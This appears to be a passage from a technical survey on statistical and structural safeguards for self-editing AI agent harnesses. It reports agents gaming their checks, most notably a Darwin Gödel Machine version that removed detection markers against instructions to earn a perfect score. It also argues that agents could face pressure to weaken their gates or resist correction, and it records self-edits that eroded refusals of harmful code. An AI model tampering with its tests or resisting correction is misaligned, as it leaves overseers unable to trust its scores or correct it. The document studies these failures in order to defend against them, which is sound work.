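
Wei and colleagues give a rule that does. Suppose the agent makes up to *K* candidate edits in each of *T* rounds. Each task has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Once the candidates for a round are final, the deployer draws *m* fresh tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in making the candidates. Let Δ̂ be the candidate's average loss on them minus the current version's. The gate accepts the candidate only if

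Δ̂ + √(2 ln(*KT*/δ)/*m*) < 0

With probability at least 1 − δ, every edit accepted during the run then truly lowers the expected loss.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality (1963). Each task's difference in loss lies between −1 and 1, so the chance that the average of *m* independent differences falls below its true value by ε or more is at most exp(−*m*ε²/2). The run includes at most *KT* comparisons. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of their averages falls this far below its true value is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most *KT* · exp(−*m*ε²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin.

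With one candidate per round, ten rounds and δ = 0.05, *KT*/δ is 200 and its natural logarithm is 5.30. On 89 tasks, the size of the set that Lin and colleagues used, the margin is √(10.6/89) = 0.345. An edit would have to raise the success rate by more than 34.5 points. Lin and colleagues' whole campaign gained 7.3 points. Certifying a measured gain of that size takes

*m* = 2 × 5.298/0.073² ≈ 1,989

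fresh tasks a round, or 19,890 over ten rounds.

Even 1,989 tasks per round is too few, because that figure assumes each round gains 7.3 points, which was the total from ten rounds. If each round had added a tenth of that, certifying each step would take about 199,000 tasks per round. A deployer who only needs to know whether the final harness beats the original could test it once, on 1,124 fresh tasks. The number of candidates matters much less than the size of the gain. Testing ten per round instead of one raises the requirement only from 1,989 tasks to 2,853.

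The 7.3-point threshold applies to the measured gain, so about half the time the gate will reject a good edit whose true gain is exactly 7.3 points. By the same inequality, about 6,100 tasks a round would guarantee at least a 95% chance of accepting it.

However, Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for edits that change the result of almost every task. The paired coin-toss test needs far fewer tasks when each is either passed or failed and most results stay the same. Dividing the 5% error allowance among ten comparisons leaves 0.5% for each. On 89 fresh tasks, eight fixes with no regressions would meet that standard, a gain of 9 points. On 200 fresh tasks, 20 fixes and five regressions would also meet it, a net gain of 7.5 points. A deployer might therefore need only about a tenth of the 1,989 tasks.

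Neither calculation depends on which edits the agent may make. As long as the candidate is final before the deployer draws the tasks, certifying a given gain takes the same number of tasks whether the agent switched a tool or rewrote its control loop.

### Weighing fixes against changes to solved tasks

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, treat failed and solved tasks separately. Several of them also built MOSS. Let *Z* be the agent's failure rate and *L* the part of the change in its average score that comes from tasks it fails. Let *D* be the average size of the change, up or down, in the expected score on tasks it already solves. (A task that the agent sometimes fails counts partly in each group.) Then

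true gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*

If the booking assistant fails 30% of its tasks and an edit changes the expected scores on solved tasks by 0.05 on average, the edit is certain to help when *L* exceeds 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035.

To use this condition, the deployer chooses a minimum for *L* and a maximum *d* for *D* before testing. The gate accepts an edit if its measured values meet both limits and the minimum gain still exceeds the maximum loss after allowing for errors in all the estimates.

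This rule has a performance ceiling. A good agent has few failures left to fix, so *L* can't be large, while the rule always treats the full allowance *d* as a possible loss. It can certify an edit only if the agent's current average score is below

1 − (1 − *Z*)*d* − ε

where ε is the combined estimation error. If the score is just the success rate, it equals 1 − *Z*, and the ceiling becomes (1 − ε)/(1 + *d*). With *d* = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, that is 93.3%. An agent above this level can't get any edit approved, even one that fixes several tasks and breaks none.

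Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts the losses measured for the candidate instead of the full allowance, so it can certify edits above this ceiling. But the remaining gains shrink as the agent improves, and smaller gains take more testing to confirm. For a fixed rate of flagged failures, where a flagged run can still earn partial credit, they prove that the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the distance from a perfect score. They also show that, in one construction, a number of tasks and a number of runs per task each of order 1/*u*² are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Moving from an average score of 0.90 to 0.99 therefore raises the minimum number of runs tenfold and, in that construction, raises the sufficient number of tasks and the sufficient number of runs per task roughly a hundredfold each.

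Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, shows that a cautious gate can reject useful edits. They generated 288 edits to a Python harness and tested each on 48 tasks, and only two passed. When they ran the edits repeatedly on 56 other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the edits had been generated. The target was lenient and tolerated an average change of 0.50 on solved tasks, so many of those edits may not have helped overall. But one rejected edit raised the success rate on the 56 tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The gate had rejected it because 48 tasks were too few to be sure enough of its gain.

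### What it costs to reuse a test set

Few deployers can find thousands of new tasks every round, so most systems test every edit on the same ones. An agent that keeps the edits that pass and builds on them gradually adapts to that test set, even if it never sees the questions.

A union bound can cover this dependence if it includes every comparison that the gate could possibly have made, instead of only those it did make. If there are *N* possible comparisons and *g* is the gain to certify, the test set needs

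*m* = 2 ln(*N*/δ)/*g*²

tasks, and *N* depends on the edit space.

Suppose the agent chooses from 200 typed edits in each round. Over ten rounds it adopts one of the 200 or none each time, which gives 201¹⁰ possible histories with at most ten comparisons in each. Then

ln(*N*/δ) = ln(10 × 201¹⁰/0.05) = 53.03 + 5.30 = 58.33

and a gain of 7.3 points takes about 21,900 tasks. (Histories that begin alike share comparisons, and counting each of those only once lowers the figure to about 21,000.)

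Now suppose the agent may write any 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each edit is one of 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts, so ten rounds allow about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ histories. The natural logarithm of that number is about 115,129, so the test set needs about 43 million tasks, nearly 2,000 times as many as for the typed edits.

The number of test tasks required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible edits, and so in proportion to the length of a free-text edit. Reusing one test set saves no tasks even with 200 typed options, because the reused set needs 21,900 tasks and fresh sets would need only 19,890 in all. Reuse also means running every candidate on all 21,900 tasks.

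Reusing the same test tasks works better if the set of agents that edits can produce is small. If an agent has 20 tools and each edit turns one on or off, there are 2²⁰ possible agents and 20 possible edits to each, or about 21 million comparisons. A set of 7,452 tasks is enough for all of them, for any number of rounds.

### Bounding the capacity of the reachable set

Counting comparisons no longer works if there are infinitely many, for example because prompts have no length limit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses a measure of capacity that can be finite even for an infinite family.

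A family of yes-or-no rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labeling the cases yes or no, some rule in the family produces those labels. The family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Suppose the booking assistant can learn only rules of the form "refuse any meeting before time *t*". There are infinitely many such rules, but their VC dimension is 1. Some rule refuses a 9:00 meeting and another allows it, but no rule allows 9:00 and refuses 11:00. If the assistant may instead store any list of forbidden times, it can produce every combination of refusals and acceptances for any finite set of times, so the VC dimension is infinite.

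Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent's task stays learnable if and only if the family of rules it can reach has bounded VC dimension. *Learnable* means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to come that close to the best rule in the family, whatever the distribution of tasks. If the VC dimension is at most *V*, *m* examples are enough to estimate the error of every rule in the family to within about √(*V*/*m*). If it is unbounded, for any number of examples there is a larger set of cases that the family can label in every possible way, so the examples seen give no information about the labels of the other cases.

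The reachable family contains only the versions that the agent's own rule for adopting edits would lead it to, so it can be smaller than the reachable set *R*. The bound must cover the whole family at once. Any single version of the agent is one rule, with VC dimension 0, so checking versions one at a time does not show the family's capacity. For the same reason, an agent that can edit both its prompts and its tools needs a limit on the combination, not just one for each.

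An agent with a limit on edit length and number of rounds cannot cross this boundary, because it can reach only a finite number of rules. A family of *N* rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*, or about 166,000 for ten edits of 1,000 freely chosen tokens each. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about growth. It applies to prompts as well as code, because under Qiu and colleagues' assumptions, prompts of unlimited length can express every computable rule and so have infinite capacity.

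The theorem leads to an acceptance rule with two gates:

- *Validation margin.* The candidate's measured loss must be lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest error that the test set is likely to make on any rule in the family, and τ is the true improvement that the deployer wants.
- *Capacity cap.* The candidate must belong to a family that the deployer chose in advance, with a known limit on its VC dimension.

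The first gate includes ε twice because the test set loss may be too low for the candidate and too high for the current version. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true loss by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts out failing 30% of its tasks, the best version in the family fails 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten edits.

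The deployer can reuse one test set for all these decisions, since ε covers the whole family, but must choose the family and thresholds without looking at the test results. It is harder to calculate the capacity of a family of agents that edit prompts, tools and code. Wang, Dorchen and Jin leave this problem open, and a loose upper limit on capacity would again require the enormous test sets of the previous calculation.

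### Charging less for likely edits

The figure of 43 million tasks treats every string of 1,000 tokens as equally likely, although nearly all are gibberish that no model would propose. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) starts from the standard result that if *k* bits are enough to describe a model, then with high probability its score on a test set of *m* cases overstates its true performance by at most a constant times √(*k*/*m*). A text that a language model predicts well has a short description, even if it contains many words.

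The same idea can replace the equal shares in the union bound with unequal ones. Let *P*(*e*) be the probability that a language model gives to an edit *e*. If the deployer assigns each edit a share δ*P*(*e*) of the error allowance, the shares add up to no more than δ. The penalty for an edit is then ln(1/*P*(*e*)), measured in units called nats, so likely edits have smaller penalties. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande et al., 2023) applies this approach to prompts using PAC-Bayes theory, a method for bounding errors with a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data.

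*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) measured the penalty for prompts that ask a Gemini model to detect hate speech. The penalty for "Is this hate speech?" was 17.4 nats when the distribution was based on a short description of the task, compared with 58 nats for five tokens if every token were equally likely. A 30-word prompt tuned only for accuracy had a penalty of 83.3 nats. It made fewer mistakes than the short prompt on the training examples (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on new ones (14.1% against 11.2%), though this was a single small comparison.

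Ten edits as probable as the short prompt would need a reused test set of about 67,000 tasks, and ten as probable as the longer one would need about 314,000. Ten 1,000-token edits, each with a negative log-likelihood of 2 nats per token, would still need 7.5 million. Using likelihood removes much of the excess from the worst-case requirement, but long free-text edits are still hard to certify. The bounds are also loose. The best one that Madras and colleagues obtained allowed an error rate of up to 46.8% for a prompt that was wrong 11.2% of the time.

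### Limiting what the agent learns from the test

A test set can mislead the gate only to the extent that information about it gets into later edits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows that the length of an analysis's output limits how much the output can reveal about the data. A deployer can therefore limit the feedback the test gives instead of limiting the edits.

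Suppose the agent develops its edits on separate tasks and learns nothing from the test set except whether the gate accepted each one. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) analyzes such cases as a branching tree. In the first round there is one candidate. The second candidate can depend on the first answer, so there are two possibilities, then four, and so on. (The proposer may also choose at random, provided the choices don't depend on the test set.) Ten rounds give

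1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

possible comparisons, and a gain of 7.3 points takes 3,725 tasks for any edit space, including arbitrary code.

If the gate instead reports the exact difference in the number of passed tasks, the tree has far more branches, and the requirement rises to about 39,000. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar safeguard for machine-learning competitions, where entrants can otherwise tune their submissions to the leaderboard. The method updates the published score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set amount.

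The table compares the test sets needed to certify gains of 7.3 points over ten rounds, with one candidate per round and a 5% chance of any error.

| Permitted edits | Test set | Possible comparisons | Tasks needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Fresh each round | 10 | 19,890 |
| Any | Reused, agent learns only "accepted" or "rejected" | 1,023 | 3,725 |
| One switch among 20 tools | Reused, unlimited feedback | 21 million | 7,452 |
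| One of 200 typed edits | Reused, unlimited feedback | 10 × 201¹⁰ | About 21,900 |
| Any 1,000 tokens | Reused, unlimited feedback | 10 × 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | About 43 million |

Allowing more expressive edits therefore requires more test tasks mainly when the agent can study its test results. A deployer who keeps the results secret can test code edits with fewer tasks than typed edits would need under full feedback. This holds only if the results stay secret, and error messages, logs of failed runs and an engineer's hints can all reveal more than one bit per round.

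### The checks in Self-Harness

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose gate is typical of current practice. A model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by what the tests rejected and what the agent did to cause it, so two runs that both time out can fall into different groups. The same model then proposes several small, distinct edits to listed parts of its harness, such as its instructions, tools and limits on repeated tool calls.

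The system divides the tasks into a held-in set, whose failures the model studies, and a held-out set, whose records the model never sees. The gate accepts an edit if the number of passes rises on at least one set and doesn't fall on the other. If the gate accepts several edits in the same round, the system merges them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks twice each, leaving out those that needed images or unreliable websites. The success rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9% with MiniMax M2.5, from 18.0% to 36.7% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from 46.1% to 57.0% with GLM-5. For MiniMax, one accepted edit added an instruction to create the required output file early, and another redirected the agent after 50 tool messages. All three models' scores also rose on both sets of SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld.

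The gate makes no allowance for chance. Suppose an edit has no effect, and each set has a 15% chance of an exact tie between two runs. Each set's score then has a 57.5% chance of not falling. The chance that neither score falls and at least one rises is 0.575² − 0.15² ≈ 0.31, so the gate would accept nearly a third of such edits. Running each task twice reduces the noise from individual runs but adds no new tasks.

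Keeping the held-out records from the model limits how closely the edits can adapt to that set. But the reported percentages imply that the held-out set for Terminal-Bench has only 21 tasks. With a set that small, the general bound for ten rounds would require a gain of 97 points even if the model learned only one bit per round, and the held-out gains were 14 to 21 points. Wei and colleagues also point out that the system reuses this set, so their guarantee doesn't apply, and that a merged harness needs a fresh test. Two edits that pass separately can interfere with each other, as some of Lin and colleagues' components did.

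The held-out scores also overstate the final gains somewhat, because the gate used the same tasks to choose the edits. Luck is very unlikely to explain the largest improvements, such as GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out AppWorld tasks. Luck could explain much of the same model's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on 33 held-out software repairs, which is one more success in 66 attempts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger gates for higher-stakes changes.

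### Harms that a passing score can hide

An edit can pass all these rules and still do occasional serious harm. Suppose an edit to the booking assistant fixes 8% of its tasks but makes the assistant delete the calendar once in 1,000 tasks. The average score rises, and a test of 89 tasks has a 91% chance of including no deletion. Limits on average change also don't prevent harm to small groups of tasks. Under Cai and colleagues' first condition, an allowance of 0.05 would let an edit break every task in a group that makes up 5% of the solved tasks, such as all the bookings for one user.

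Small losses can also add up across edits. *HarnessX* has a stricter gate than Self-Harness because it rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a previously solved task in both of two attempts. In one experiment, *HarnessX* accepted five edits of the same type in a row. The sixth caused a visible drop of 14.0%, which its developers attribute to interactions that had built up below the gate's threshold. According to Wei and colleagues' analysis, the total loss allowed on an old group of tasks is the sum of the losses allowed at each step. If each of ten edits can lower the score by one point unnoticed, together they can lower it by ten. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal such a decline sooner.

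Passing is also weak evidence of how the agent will do on tasks of a different kind. All three guarantees depend on the test tasks coming from the same distribution as the tasks the agent will face, and Wei and colleagues' rule covers only an equal mixture of the distributions from past rounds. An edit may make an assistant better at handling the office meetings it was tested on but worse at planning trips across time zones. The edit itself can change which tasks the agent faces, because people tend to give harder tasks to an agent that has improved.

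The evaluator can also be wrong. If its average loss differs from the true loss by up to η for each version of the agent, an apparent gain can be too large by up to 2η, so Wei and colleagues add 2η to the margin. With η at 3 points, only 1.3 points of a 7.3-point gain are left to allow for chance, and the number of fresh tasks needed per round rises from 1,989 to about 62,700. If η is 3.65 points or more, no number of tasks is enough to confirm that gain.

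## Keeping the tests, the permissions and the approval rule out of the agent's reach

Every guarantee from testing depends on the agent being unable to alter the tests, the records behind them or the rule for accepting edits. An agent that can lower its own pass mark can pass without improving. Some parts of the system therefore have to stay uneditable in every tier, including the one that allows arbitrary code rewriting.

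### What no tier should include

| Part | What the booking assistant could do by editing it | Where to keep it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Stop counting double bookings as failures | A separate machine that holds the tests and computes the scores |
| Gate | Lower the margin that an edit has to beat | The program that installs new versions of the agent |
| Logs | Delete the record of a failed booking | A store that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones |
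| Permissions | Give itself access to the user's email | The operating system and the services that the tools call |
| Spending limits | Raise its daily limit from $50 to $5,000 | The payment provider's settings |
| Means of stopping the agent | Restart itself after a shutdown | A supervising program under another account |

The evaluator, the gate and the logs let the deployer judge edits. Permissions, spending limits and a way to stop the agent reduce the damage when that judgment is wrong. For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops, force and speed limits, and authorization checks out of the agent's reach, because restoring old software can't undo an injury.

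An off switch inside the harness is unreliable even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. If the control loop checks a "stop" setting between steps, a rewrite meant to make the loop faster could accidentally remove that check. A supervising program can end the agent's process whatever the loop contains. It should also cancel the agent's credentials, in case a scheduled job or a second copy is still running.

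### Controlling where the agent can write

A gate that reads each edit and rejects any that would change these parts cannot fully protect them. No such check can classify all code correctly, and even a memory entry can lead to a forbidden change.

An operating system can protect a file without predicting what a program will do. Whenever a program tries to write to the file, the system checks whether the file's permissions allow the program's account to do so. The result is the same whether the attempt came from rewritten code, a shell command or a memory entry. This protection can therefore hold even if the agent is allowed to rewrite every file in its harness.

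These limits work only if they are enforced outside the harness. In many agents, the step that asks the user for approval is a function in the harness's control loop, and an agent that may rewrite the loop can remove it. A separate program running under another account therefore has to hold the credentials and ask the user for approval before using them.

Write-protecting the test files isn't enough. If the scoring program loads the agent's code into its own process, that code can replace the scoring function in memory while the file on disk stays the same. The scoring program may also load a library or a setting from a folder that the agent can change. An agent that can read the expected answers can copy them without changing anything. To avoid these problems, the deployer can run the edited agent in its own container, copy out only its results and score them elsewhere.

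The audit of the reachable set applies here too. None of the six parts should be on the list of items the agent can change, nor should any program, library or setting they rely on. A configuration mistake or an operating system flaw could still let the agent change them, but the deployer can look for many such mistakes before the agent's first edit by logging in under the agent's account and attempting the forbidden writes.

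### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 showed how much an agent can gain from rewriting its own code, and how a check can fail when its evidence comes from that code.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one coding agent that had a shell and a simple file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version attempted ten coding tasks, and more if it did well. Every version that still ran and could edit code joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Scores dropped twice in the best agent's line of descent, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line.

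The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Useful edits let the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the process. With that model, the final agent solved 59.5% of 200 software repair tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original.

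In a side experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in the model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the records of real tool calls. A checking program then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three tasks and received a score of up to 2.

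Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits without curing the fault. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program could no longer detect the fault.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent during self-editing, and they report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when they didn't hide it. Hiding the program couldn't prevent the cheating entirely, because the agent's own code produced the evidence being checked. If a separate program had run the tools and recorded each call, the checker could have compared the calls in the model's text with a record that no edit to the agent could change.

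Many later designs, including *HERA* and Wei and colleagues' framework, draw the boundary more explicitly. Lin and colleagues make some files read-only to the editing agent. Other designs need more care. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a system that designs optimization algorithms. One of its agents edits a project's code, and another edits both agents' instructions, including its own. The project's core files include its testing procedure, so anyone adapting this design should run the final tests from a separate, protected copy.

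### The regress of gates

A gate that never changes can be flawed. The gate that Cai and colleagues tested on data-science problems rejected at least one edit that clearly helped, and an agent might find a better rule. But if the agent may edit the gate, that edit needs its own check, and if the agent may edit that check too, the same problem recurs indefinitely.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that their two-gate guarantee holds only if the gate stays intact. They add that an agent that chooses edits by their measured benefit may face pressure to weaken the gate, since the gate blocks some edits that would raise the agent's score. They name three ways to protect the gate but don't claim that these fully solve the problem.

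One is immutability, meaning that nothing can change the gate while the agent is in service. This is easy to check, because a file's digital fingerprint shows whether it has changed. But immutability also makes mistakes permanent. If the booking assistant's tests cover only office meetings, they will still cover only those after its users start planning trips abroad. A rule with a performance ceiling, like Cai and colleagues' first rule, would keep that ceiling.

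With external enforcement, only a person or a separate system can change the gate, though the agent may still suggest improvements. Reviewing its suggestions takes time and expertise, and the reviewers become a bottleneck if suggestions arrive faster than they can study them. A well-written argument for a bad change might also persuade them. No gate checks the reviewers' own decisions, so the regress of checks ends with them.

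The third protection lets the agent change its gate only if it can certify that the new gate preserves a stated property. Wang, Dorchen and Jin require that the family of rules the agent can reach stay within a fixed limit on capacity. Reducing the required improvement from 2 percentage points to 1 could pass because it leaves the family the same, but removing the capacity limit would fail.

This method allows the most improvement but is the hardest to carry out. Someone has to state the property exactly, and the agent has to prove that the new gate preserves it. The proof covers only the stated property, so a new gate could respect the capacity limit but stop testing for double bookings. The program that checks the proof must itself stay fixed, so the method makes the immutable part smaller but does not remove it.

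Testing a new gate, instead of proving something about it, would require a sample of edits rather than tasks. If the gate rejected all 59 edits in a random sample of known bad edits, that would show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than about 5% of bad edits. Each edit in the sample would need its own tests to establish that it was bad.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

An agent can get better at producing edits without changing the gate that accepts or rejects them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote a fixed step that turned each agent's logs into an instruction for its next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts.

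On Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the earlier system. The researchers also tried two tasks that have little to do with editing code. One was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The table gives the median test score of five runs.

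| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent whose original meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The advantage over the hand-adapted system is not statistically significant. The starting score of zero for paper decisions is also misleading, because the agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing the format.

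A test on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, gives better evidence that the meta agents had improved. Each meta agent stayed fixed while it rewrote a task agent for 50 rounds. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero, while evolved meta agents raised the original task agent's score by 0.620. Evolved task agents paired with the original meta agent gained only 0.100. The evolved meta agents had added a record of every version's scores and a memory of lessons from earlier rounds.

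The benefit of starting with evolved hyperagents was mostly speed. After 200 rounds of full self-editing, runs that began with them reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

The hyperagents in these experiments could change how they produced new versions, but they couldn't change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. This suggests that a deployer can let an agent change its improvement procedure without letting it change the tests that each new version faces.

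Another experiment let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Their average score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' fixed rule. None of these differences is significant, and the agents never had the chance to improve the researchers' rule. Still, the experiment gives no sign that keeping the rule fixed reduced performance.

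In their safety discussion, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe running the agents' code in containers with limited resources and no general internet access, logging every change and keeping people involved. They warn that self-modifying systems could change much faster than people can audit them, and that these safeguards may become inadequate as the systems grow more capable. Yet they propose, as future work, letting agents modify the evaluation procedure and eventually the environment they run in. This would remove a boundary that the researchers kept to prevent agents from gaming their scores, so the regress of gates would have to be resolved first.

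### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

Write protection would matter less if agents had no reason to tamper with their own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied ideal agents, which always choose the action with the highest expected utility. It found that whether such an agent has a reason to change its goals depends on how it values a future in which they have changed.

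Suppose the booking assistant's utility is the number of its next 100 bookings that cause no clash. It expects 90 if it keeps this goal. It could instead edit the goal to count every booking as a success, but it would then stop checking the calendar, and only 60 bookings would cause no clash.

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Edit the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 90 | 100 | Edit |
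| By its current goal, ignoring how the edit will change its behavior ("ignorant") | 90 | 90 | Either |
| By its current goal, allowing for the change in its behavior ("realistic") | 90 | 60 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that being able to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. A hedonistic agent has reason to adopt the easiest possible goal, and an ignorant one may damage itself by accident.

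Even for a realistic agent, the result covers changes to the goal but not to the information the agent uses to measure its success. If the booking assistant's utility depended on the clashes shown in a log, it could still gain by falsifying the log. The argument also applies to mistaken goals, so a realistic agent with a badly specified goal would have reason to resist correction. The means of stopping it must therefore work without its cooperation.

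Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that self-modification is no longer harmless when the agent's rationality is limited. If the agent sometimes fails to choose the best available action, the damage can grow exponentially over time, because one bad edit can make later choices worse. Agents built on language models have no explicit utility function, so a deployer can't conclude from either result that a particular agent will leave its goals or its tests alone.

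### Creating a tool should not grant authority to use it

A deployer who lets an agent write new tools must decide what those tools may do. Wei and colleagues recommend that an agent should never gain authority by creating a capability. They support this by argument rather than experiment, but the argument is strong. If every new tool receives the harness's credentials, an agent that can write tools can do anything those credentials allow.

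Suppose the booking assistant writes a tool called `refund_booking`, which asks a payment provider to return a customer's money. The assistant can test the tool in a sandbox with an imitation payment service. To move real money, the tool needs a credential held by a separate program, the broker. The broker checks each request against a list of permissions that the assistant can't edit, which states whether the tool may make refunds, up to what amount and until what date. A new tool isn't on the list, so the broker refuses its requests until a person adds it.

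The grant has to apply to one exact version of the tool. Otherwise, the assistant could get a harmless version approved and rewrite it afterward. The broker must also track which tool a request originally came from. If `refund_booking` has no grant but can call an older tool that has one, it can still issue refunds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

As with tool selection, combinations are harder to control, since an agent granted separate permissions to read the calendar and send email can leak the calendar. Wei and colleagues list two open problems: checking how combined tools behave, and withdrawing permissions when a tool's dependencies change. For actions with serious consequences, they recommend authorization and physical or spending limits, since rolling back an edit restores only what the rollback system covers and can't recover money the agent has already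 sent.

Separating capability from authority makes a wide edit space less dangerous. The agent may then write any program, but doing so gives it no new access to money, private data or other machines. The deployer faces delays, because somebody has to review each request for a new permission.

### When the wrong behavior passes the tests

An agent can pass well-protected tests without doing what the deployer intended. If the booking assistant's tests count only double bookings, an edit that makes it refuse every request earns a perfect score, even with the tests untouched and the logs accurate.

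In a milder case from one of the hyperagent runs, a version of the agent predicted conference decisions with 63% accuracy but rejected 62% of the papers that the conferences had accepted. A later version recognized 64% of the accepted papers, but its overall accuracy was 61%. The meta agent described the earlier version as "too harsh" in its notes, but a gate based only on accuracy would have ranked it higher. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't guarantee good reviewing, because the score measures agreement with past decisions, including any biases in them.

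Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend using several measures, replacing tests regularly, and keeping people involved. A minimum recognition rate for accepted papers, for example, would have ruled out the harsh version. But since the agent can't edit the evaluator, a person has to notice that this requirement is missing and add it.

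## How self-made edits have gone wrong, from memory to code

Agents have become less safe through edits to almost every part of themselves, and some of the largest recorded losses come from agents that changed only their memory. The four main causes are instructions planted by outsiders, mistakes by the agent, pursuit of a measure that leaves out something important, and drift through a series of edits that each look harmless. Restricting which edits an agent may make helps much more against some of these causes than others.

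### Safety lost through memory, workflow, tools and retraining

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changed as agents revised their memory, tools, model or workflow (the order in which an agent calls its model and combines the answers).

In their main memory experiment, the researchers had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B save strategies from its earlier attempts over three rounds of software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen test. Without the saved strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and fulfilled 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. The model's weights stayed the same, and the strategies came from ordinary programming work.

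A search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, using simple programming exercises. The best workflow made three attempts at each exercise and then picked one, and nothing in it looked dangerous. But on RedCode-Gen, which tests whether agents will write harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and fulfilled requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to favor detailed answers. In one case it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server rather than a harmless simulation that only printed messages.

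The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second gave it a reason to reuse that tool on something risky, such as an archive whose file names would put files outside the target folder. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of those cases the tool had a security flaw, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with agents that wrote new code for each task. That code might contain the same flaws, so the 65.5% doesn't show how much harm comes from keeping the tools.

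Agents were also poor at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.28% of the samples. An instruction to assess each project's safety first raised that to 69.0%.

Retraining caused a more gradual loss of safety. When two small models trained themselves on coding problems they invented, their safety scores declined over 200 training steps. A computer-use agent that retrained itself stopped avoiding phishing websites.

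### Memories of the wrong kind of success

An agent can also learn from its memory that a harmful action earns good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings for reassuring people. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. On average across seven models, agents with these histories acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, compared with 0% without the histories.

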